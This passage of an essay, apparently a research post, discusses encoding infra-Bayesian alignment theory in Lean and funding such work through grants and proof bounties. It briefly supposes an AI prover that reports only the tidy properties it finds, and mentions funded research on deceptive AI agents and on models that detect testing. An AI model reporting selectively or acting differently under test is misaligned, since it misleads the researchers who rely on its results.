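Infra-Bayesian logic is a formal language for writing hypotheses. The length of a hypothesis would measure its complexity, so an agent could give simpler hypotheses more weight. In Kosoy's original proposal, the meaning of each predicate is an ultracontribution. "Or" combines two ultracontributions into the smallest one that contains both, and "and" takes their intersection. She required these operations to be continuous, so that small changes in the inputs have small effects. She later added a note that "and" is continuous only on finite sets.

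To see why, suppose *X* is a number between 0 and 1. Let one statement be "*X* is ½ − 1/*i*" and another be "*X* is ½ + 1/*i*". Joining them with "and" gives a contradiction for every *i*. But as *i* grows, both statements approach "*X* is ½", and joining that statement to itself gives a consistent statement.

Other researchers, with ideas from Kosoy, looked for a mathematical setting in which the full language would work. They tried:

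- dropping continuity, but then translating a predicate through two functions in turn can give a different result from translating it through the combined function;
- requiring only a one-sided form of continuity, which had the same problem;
- blurring the ultracontributions slightly, which made "and" continuous but broke the translation of predicates;
- correcting the translation and limiting how far any operation could stretch distances, but "and" exceeded the limit;
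- allowing more stretching, which broke the combination of functions again.

None of these worked, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the obstacle was technical or more fundamental. A simpler version of the logic, restricted to finite sets and without predicates about other predicates, works and covers all their examples. A formalizer could encode that version now, but any encoding of the full language would be a guess.

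### How much of an early library would have needed rewriting

Nobody wrote a Lean library of infra-Bayesianism in 2020, so we can only estimate how much of one would still match the current theory. The table assumes that somebody encoded the 2020 posts in full and later wanted to update the library. The shares of the code and the amounts to rewrite are guesses based on the history above.

| Part of the library | Share of the code | Amount to rewrite | Reason |
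|---|---|---|---|
| Convex sets, measures and limits | 30% | 0–10% | Every version uses this ordinary mathematics. |
| Basic objects | 25% | 40–80% | Negative probabilities disappear, and the theorists later replaced their definition of when two objects are close. |
| Updating | 15% | 40–80% | Offsets still matter, but the simpler objects restrict them. |
| Belief functions and the Nirvana trick | 20% | 50–100% | Hypotheses no longer need a special reward. |
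| Learning and regret | 10% | 20–50% | The main definitions keep their form but use different objects. |

Multiplying the two middle columns and adding the results gives a total of 28 to 60 per cent. If ordinary mathematics made up half the library instead, the total would be 20 to 46 per cent.

A library of Kosoy's original credal sets would have needed much less rewriting, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of its contents. Its hypotheses would have needed actions as well as observations, but the definitions of a credal set and its worst-case expectation would not have changed. In a library of physicalism, perhaps a quarter to a half would have needed rewriting, mostly the treatment of losses and decisions that depended on monotonicity.

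The timing calculation uses a 30 per cent chance of replacement within a year. That figure therefore looks much too high for credal sets, but it is plausible for physicalism and too low for the full version of infra-Bayesian logic.

### How a library could freeze a definition

Besides the work of rewriting, another worry is that a library could make people less willing to change a definition.

One reason is the effort already spent. When Appel found that the incomplete models didn't work, he and Kosoy could drop them without losing much work. If they had already had 50,000 lines of checked proofs, they might have tried harder to save the old definition. Cheap AI labour reduces the pressure to keep a definition, but people who had reviewed hundreds of statements would still have to review them again.

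Provers could add to the problem if developers reward them for each theorem they prove, because they would then gain more by extending existing definitions than by questioning them. Given the original bridge transform, a prover could have proved hundreds of valid theorems about selfish agents that care only about their best-off copy. The Manifund applicant's suggested bounties would create the same incentive, unless some paid for showing that a definition has an unacceptable consequence.

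Newcomers would learn whichever version the library contained. This already happens to some extent with prose, as many later posts link to the outdated 2020 introduction. One reader called the original sequence their favourite agent foundations work of 2020 but admitted they didn't understand it. People in that position can't judge a definition for themselves and will probably trust the official one. A newcomer who has only read an outdated definition can switch fairly easily, but one who has written code based on it has a reason to keep it.

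### Whether the right objects exist yet

These pressures would do the most harm if the field were still far from the right definitions. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair argues that researchers in the field are using mathematics to understand a real phenomenon but are still looking for the right mathematical objects. He compares the field to the theory of computation, where a good definition of computation let people answer important questions without checking the answers against physical machines. Altair thinks researchers can find equally natural definitions of a corrigible agent (one that accepts correction) and of a powerful optimizer that stays under control.

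If Altair is right, a library built today would mostly contain guesses, but his comparison also suggests that early guesses can remain useful. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation in very different ways, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. Anyone who had formalized Church's definition could have kept all of that work by adding a proof of the equivalence. A formalization of credal sets could be kept in a similar way, although credal sets are a special case of the later objects and not equivalent to them.

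A commenter on Altair's post doubts that agency will get a neat formal definition as computation did, since many intuitive ideas never have and people remember the exceptions. They add that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, so theorists need experiments to find out whether their definitions match real agents. Another reader replies that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that philosophical and mathematical thinking produced relativity, information theory and Turing machines.

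If the commenter is right, the growth of a library is poor evidence that its definitions are good. Ogren shows that any intersection or mixture of physicalist hypotheses is also a physicalist hypothesis, and offers such tidy properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural. But a strong prover could test thousands of possible properties and report only the tidy ones that hold, and it could probably find a few even for a useless definition.

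### Changing a library afterwards

Formal libraries are easier to change than this suggests. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a refactoring step in which Claude Code changed more than 10,000 lines across Mathlib. He also quotes an example from Terence Tao, whose group had formalized a proof containing the constant 12. When a new paper improved the constant to 11, the group changed the number in the main theorem, and about 90 per cent of the code still worked.

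Tao's case was easy because the new number was the same kind as the old one. Replacing a set of environments with a function from policies to sets changes the type of the object, so Lean would reject nearly every statement that mentions it. The 28 to 60 per cent estimated above is probably a better guide to such changes than Tao's 10 per cent.

Mathlib has survived a much larger change. Lean 4 was not compatible with Lean 3, so Mathlib's contributors had to move the whole library, then about a million lines long. A program did a first translation and people repaired the results, finishing in 2023. This is good evidence that a community can preserve a huge formal library through a disruptive change, even without much help from AI. But the contributors were trying to keep every theorem's meaning the same, whereas alignment theorists who replace a definition want some of the theorems to change,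 and somebody has to decide which ones. Mathlib also has more than 750 contributors, far more people than work on infra-Bayesianism.

### Proofs that don't depend on the definition

Programmers often protect code from later changes by hiding details behind an interface, a list of properties that the rest of the code may use. Lean allows this too. The following interface describes a worst-case expected loss without specifying what kind of set it comes from.

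```lean
-- Illustrative sketch, not compiled
structure WorstCaseLoss (X : Type*) where
  val    : (X → ℝ) → ℝ
  mono   : ∀ f g, (∀ x, f x ≤ g x) → val f ≤ val g
  convex : ConvexOn ℝ Set.univ val
```

The line `mono` requires that larger losses never give a smaller result. The line `convex` requires that mixing two loss functions never gives a larger result than the same mixture of their separate results. Credal sets and ultracontributions both satisfy these conditions, so any theorem proved from the interface applies to both.

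Some natural theorems hold for credal sets but not for ultracontributions, so they have to stay with the definition of credal sets. One example is a sanity-check lemma of the kind recommended earlier, which states that the worst-case expectation of a constant loss of 1 is 1. If an ultracontribution consists of one contribution with total probability 0.8 and all the smaller contributions, that expectation is 0.8.

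The earlier proposition about priors and learnability would still hold after all these changes to the basic objects, but it would also hold if the formula for regret were wrong. Interfaces protect exactly the theorems that depend least on the definition, so a library also needs sanity-check lemmas whose proofs fail when the definition changes.

The bridge transform would benefit from a similar interface. Ogren's results on intersections and mixtures don't use a transform, so they would still hold if the transform were replaced again. A theorem that assumes only that the transform produces a valid physicalist hypothesis would hold for both the old and the new version. If the property that the new version lost were listed as a separate assumption, readers could see immediately which results needed it.

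### When failed proofs help

The last reply to the worry about freezing definitions is that formalization can expose a bad one before much depends on it. The best-known success of this kind concerned a proof rather than a definition. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem from a new theory that combines analysis with algebra, because he still had "some small lingering doubts" about his proof. A team led by Johan Commelin completed the check, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. According to de Moura, the team needed only minor corrections and simplified the proof, even though its members did not fully understand it.

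The project showed that people can formalize very recent mathematics, including new definitions, and learn something from doing so. It is weaker evidence that the same would work for alignment theory, because the team started with a precise theorem and a detailed proof from Scholze. The team was not trying to find out whether his definitions captured an informal idea such as agency.

Formalization would have helped infra-Bayesianism more with some errors than with others. The failure of "and" to be continuous is the kind of error that Lean exposes early, because defining the operation as a continuous function requires a proof of continuity, and none exists. Formalization could also have helped reveal the lack of a good update rule for sets of environments, because a prover could have found small counterexamples to each proposed rule. Appel discovered the problem by working carefully through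 the details, which is much of what formalization requires.

Monotonicity, however, followed from the definition. Kosoy and Appel proved it as a proposition and discussed its consequences at length. A prover would have confirmed it quickly, but a person would still have had to decide it was unacceptable. It would have helped to write down a desired property beforehand, for example that an agent can sometimes be certain a program isn't running. A prover could then have shown that the definition ruled this out.

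Placeholders could undo much of this benefit. If a formalizer had used `sorry` for the continuity of "and", a prover could have combined that false assumption with the counterexample about ½ to prove any statement. A placeholder for an open conjecture is relatively safe as long as other proofs don't rely on it, but one inside a definition affects everything that depends on it, so somebody should try to prove or refute the placeholder before anyone builds on the definition.

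## Who pays for such work

The Manifund applicant asked for very little money, giving one budget for two months of work and another for six, and had received none by 28 July 2026. Donors on Manifund pledge money to a project and get it back if the project misses its funding minimum.

| | Minimum (2 months) | Maximum (6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, including taxes | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| AI subscriptions and computing | $400 | $3,000 |
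| Contingency (with conferences and meetings in the longer version) | $600 | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,000 | $30,000 |

Neither budget pays a second person to review the statements, although review is the job that AI does least to make cheaper.

Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, asked donors on the same platform to pay a third researcher at her Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) for about a year. The request raised nothing. Her group, then just herself and Appel, had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from five sources:

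- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body;
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund;
- the Long-Term Future Fund;
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI);
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who directs it.

A Manifund page without donations is weak evidence against a project, since five other funders were paying for the same agenda. Manifund's donors do fund formal methods. Longterm Wiki's *Formal Certification Technologies for AI Safety* (2026) records a Manifund grant of $128,000 to Mirco Giacobbe in November 2025, more than four times the applicant's maximum. But that project's title suggests it is about certifying AI systems, which is a different task from writing down a theory of agents.

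If CORAL spent all of its $400,000 on its two researchers, each cost about $16,700 a month. At that rate, the applicant's six-month budget would pay for one researcher for less than two months.

### Money for formal mathematics

Formal mathematics outside alignment has far more money. Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) and the trading firm XTX Markets have committed $31.5 million to the AI for Math Fund, initially $18 million and later another $13.5 million. (The second announcement is dated March 2025 but gives a deadline of 30 March 2026, so the year is probably a mistake.) The first round supported 29 projects. Of the additional money, $10.5 million is for grants of $100,000 to $1 million, and $3 million is for micro-grants and other field-building.

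The fund looks for projects that matter to the field but that no single university or company is likely to take on. Encoding alignment theory would meet that criterion, though the fund's purpose is to advance mathematics. The applicant's $30,000 is well below the smallest regular grant, so a micro-grant would fit best.

Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX Markets, also gave $10 million in 2025 to two related projects. One is a new interface for combining Lean with ordinary language, from the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The other is the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers because volunteers can't keep up with the library's growth. The Manifund budget doesn't include money for reviewers.

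Funding for AI in mathematics also pays for writing statements without proofs. Buzzard's team will formalize the statements of hundreds of research-level theorems and recruit four postgraduate researchers to help, according to Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*. This is the best precedent for the student's question bank, although Buzzard's team will choose theorems whose meaning mathematicians already agree on.

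CSLib, the computer science library, has a steering committee with members from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Stanford and other institutions. Barrett and colleagues say the committee is responsible for raising money but give no amounts. Their plan schedules complexity theory, which logical induction needs, for 2027.

Anthropic mostly offers computing. Its *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes free and discounted subscriptions for outside researchers, research credits, and dedicated grants for larger projects, which could include formalizing major theorems or improving Lean and Mathlib. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers places to 10,000 scientists for 12 months. Standard places are free instead of $20 a month, but a verified principal investigator has to apply and then add the rest of the research group, so an independent mathematician might not qualify. A separate programme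 gives free credits to researchers at universities and nonprofits who work on scientific topics that Anthropic considers high priority. The credits cover only the company's standard models, not the internal research model that produced the Fermat proof.

### Safety programmes that could pay

ARIA has come closest to funding this work. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 "opportunity seed" grants of up to £500,000 each. One supports Kosoy's agenda at CORAL and another Dovetail Research, which also works on agent foundations. Several others concern formal verification of software or hardware. None of the 15 titles mentions encoding alignment theory in a proof assistant. One project aims to "formalise" the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows, but "formalise" there probably means stating the problem in mathematics.

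ARIA opened its first call for *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) in January 2025 and now accepts applications on a rolling basis. The seeds support ambitious research outside ARIA's larger programmes, so one could pay for both theory and formalization.

One of those larger programmes, Safeguarded AI, is building an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to model critical systems and produce formally verified work (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Theorists might use such a toolkit, but the programme now concentrates on software and physical infrastructure. Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, an automatically compiled entry, links the programme with only 50 per cent confidence to a closed award called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. Even if the match is right, the award's title suggests a grant for theory.

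The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI has since announced 60 awards and raised the total to £27 million. It says individual grants can be as large as £1 million. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that backs the project, reports that the first call also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

*Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's funding call, covers how training and inductive biases (a learner's built-in preferences among explanations that fit the data) affect a model's behavior in new situations. Kosoy hopes that her work on compositional learning will explain this for deep learning, so her agenda fits the call better than decision theory does. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* is also open to projects on problems it does not list. An applicant could reasonably propose new learning theory with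 a Lean version of its definitions. A proposal only to encode existing infra-Bayesianism would need a stronger argument.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a less specific interest. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend about $40 million over five months in 2025 on work that would improve people's understanding and control of AI, funding anything from computing credits to new research organizations. Schmidt Sciences is more explicit about what it wants to study. Its agenda starts with characterizing and forecasting misalignment in frontier AI systems, and says that existing alignment methods often fail in new situations.

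These two funders recently gave an award for experimental work. The University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026) reports that both are supporting Thilo Hagendorff's research on deceptive AI agents and on models that notice when someone is testing them. A formalization proposal has to compete with work like this, though one award doesn't establish a funding policy.

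The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller and knows agent foundations better. It expected to distribute $34.92 million from Jaan Tallinn in its 2025 round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI were among the twelve evaluators Tallinn relied on, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's grant table includes $79,000 for Algorithm Design, part of the Agent Foundations Field Network. An applicant would be less likely to have to start by explaining why anyone wants a theory of agents.

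### Why definitions attract so little money

Anyone can use a definition in a public library for free, so each funder has a reason to wait for another to pay. The person who writes the definition gets little credit, because academic careers depend mostly on new results and a good definition looks obvious once it exists. Irving's formalization of an AI safety result is an example of work that helps people who did not pay for it. Barrett and colleagues say it was the only systematic treatment of algorithmic complexity in Lean that they knew of when they planned CSLib. Irving later became chief scientist at AISI, so at least one large funder has had a scientific leader who has done this kind of work.

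AI laboratories benefit from formal mathematics because they can train provers on it. Barrett and colleagues expect CSLib to supply such training data. Laboratories have much less reason to pay for formal alignment theory, which would add only a few thousand lines of definitions.

Laboratories may be more interested in unsolved problems, which they can use to test new provers. Imperial College London presents Buzzard's statements partly as a challenge for AI systems. A laboratory might support a bank of questions about agents for the same reason, but it would favour questions that make good tests over those that theorists most need answered. Theorists should be careful about letting laboratories pay for the definitions. A formal definition of a safe agent could one day become a standard for the laboratories' own products, and the laboratories would benefit from a weak standard.

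Safety funders have to compare formalization with research like Hagendorff's, which can produce findings about systems that people already use. The benefit of a formal definition of regret is less direct, because the theory has to be roughly right, somebody has to ask a good question in it, and the answer has to change what theorists do. A sceptical donor may also point out that companies such as Axiom and Harmonic already develop AI for Lean. They will probably make provers cheaper, but they have no obvious commercial reason to encode credal sets.

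The applicant's maximum is less than 0.1% of the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend in five months, so the amounts involved can't be the main obstacle. Finding someone who understands both Lean and the theory well enough to judge the application may take the funder almost as much effort for a grant this small as for one ten times larger.

Funders who already support a theory have done much of that work. They could supplement the theorist's existing grant to fund a formal version of the main definitions, and the theorist would be available to answer questions about what each definition means. For CORAL, a supplement of 5 per cent of a year's spending would be $20,000, more than the Manifund minimum. It could produce something like Mayer's paper, which came from CORAL with a Lean version of nearly all its mathematics.

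### Small grants for statements

A grant for writing formal statements should pay for reviewed files, not for lines of code or numbers of theorems. The funder could pay half when the file compiles and its sanity-check lemmas have proofs, and the other half when someone who knows the theory and did not write the file has compared each statement with its source. The reviewer should be paid even if they reject the file.

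With the Manifund maximum of $30,000, for example, a funder could spend:

- $18,000 on writing definitions, statements and sanity-check lemmas;
- $6,000 on review;
- $3,000 on bounties;
- $3,000 on computing and on repairs after Lean or Mathlib changes.

At CORAL's apparent cost per researcher, $6,000 buys about a third of a month of review. That is enough for a few dozen statements if each takes an hour or two, but not for a thousand. The review budget therefore limits how large the library should be, and there is little point in paying someone to write statements faster than anyone can review them.

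### Computing credits

Credits are the easiest help for a laboratory to give, but they pay for a part of the work that is already cheap. The Manifund applicant planned to spend at most 10 per cent of the budget on AI and computing, so free credits would save at most $3,000, and the salary would still need funding.

Credits for running AI provers are much more useful once a set of reviewed statements exists. A theorist could then run a strong prover on every open question at once and repeat the run when a better model appears. The credits should stay valid for a year or more, because a problem that one model can't solve may be easy for the next. Ideally they would also work with several companies' models, so that a theorist does not depend on one company's opinion of which subjects deserve priority.

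### Bounties for checked proofs

Prizes for proofs used to make a lot of work for judges. In 1908, someone offered 100,000 gold marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and people submitted 621 wrong proofs in the first year, according to Anthropic. With a formal statement of the theorem, comparator could have rejected all 621 automatically. A funder can therefore accept proofs from strangers and AI systems without hiring mathematicians to read them.

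The funder still has to get the statement right before offering money, because solvers will look for the cheapest way to satisfy it. A workable scheme would have these rules:

1. The theorist first tries the problem with the provers available on an ordinary subscription, so that the funder doesn't pay for an easy proof.
2. A reviewer approves the definitions, which must contain no placeholders. The funder then publishes the file and fixes the versions of Lean and Mathlib.
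3. The file states both the conjecture and its negation, and a proof of either one earns the bounty.
4. Comparator checks each submission, and an independent checker such as nanoda checks it again.
5. A smaller bounty goes to anyone who shows that a definition is faulty.

The last rule gives solvers a reason to report a bad definition instead of building on it. The theorist can also make some faults checkable by listing in advance statements that ought to be false. For the expected-utility axioms described earlier, one such statement is "every agent that satisfies these axioms is indifferent between all lotteries". Proving it would have automatically earned the smaller bounty and exposed the mistake in the continuity axiom.

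Other faults need a person's judgement. Suppose a solver refutes a conjecture about credal sets with the empty set, which the definition should have excluded. This follows the rules but does not answer the theorist's question. The fairest response is to pay the smaller bounty, correct the definition and offer the full bounty again. The funder should announce that rule, and name the person who will apply it, before anyone starts work.

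The size of a bounty should reflect the falling cost of proofs. Suppose a proof costs a solver $4,000 today and the cost halves every six months. A funder could offer $4,000 now, or start at $100 and add $100 each month. The rising offer first exceeds the solver's cost after 11 months, when the offer is $1,200 and the proof costs about $1,120. Waiting saves the funder $2,800, so paying now makes sense only if having the answer sooner is worth more than about $255 a month. Buzzard's grant, the subject of The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand*, partly illustrates the danger of paying the full price early.

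Competition can make bounties wasteful. If three equally good solvers each spend $1,000 on the same proof and only the first gets paid, each has a one-in-three chance, so none should start unless the bounty is at least $3,000. The funder can avoid this by letting a solver reserve a problem for two weeks with a small deposit, refunded if they submit a valid proof. Deposits would also discourage people from submitting enormous files that take days to check.

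Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform that breaks a theorem into "missions", small proofs that people and AI agents can work on in parallel. For larger problems, a funder could pay for each mission, which would reward useful lemmas even if nobody finishes the theorem. The funder should hold back part of the money until the whole proof is complete, because a solver who also chose the missions could otherwise collect payments for easy lemmas that don't help prove the theorem.
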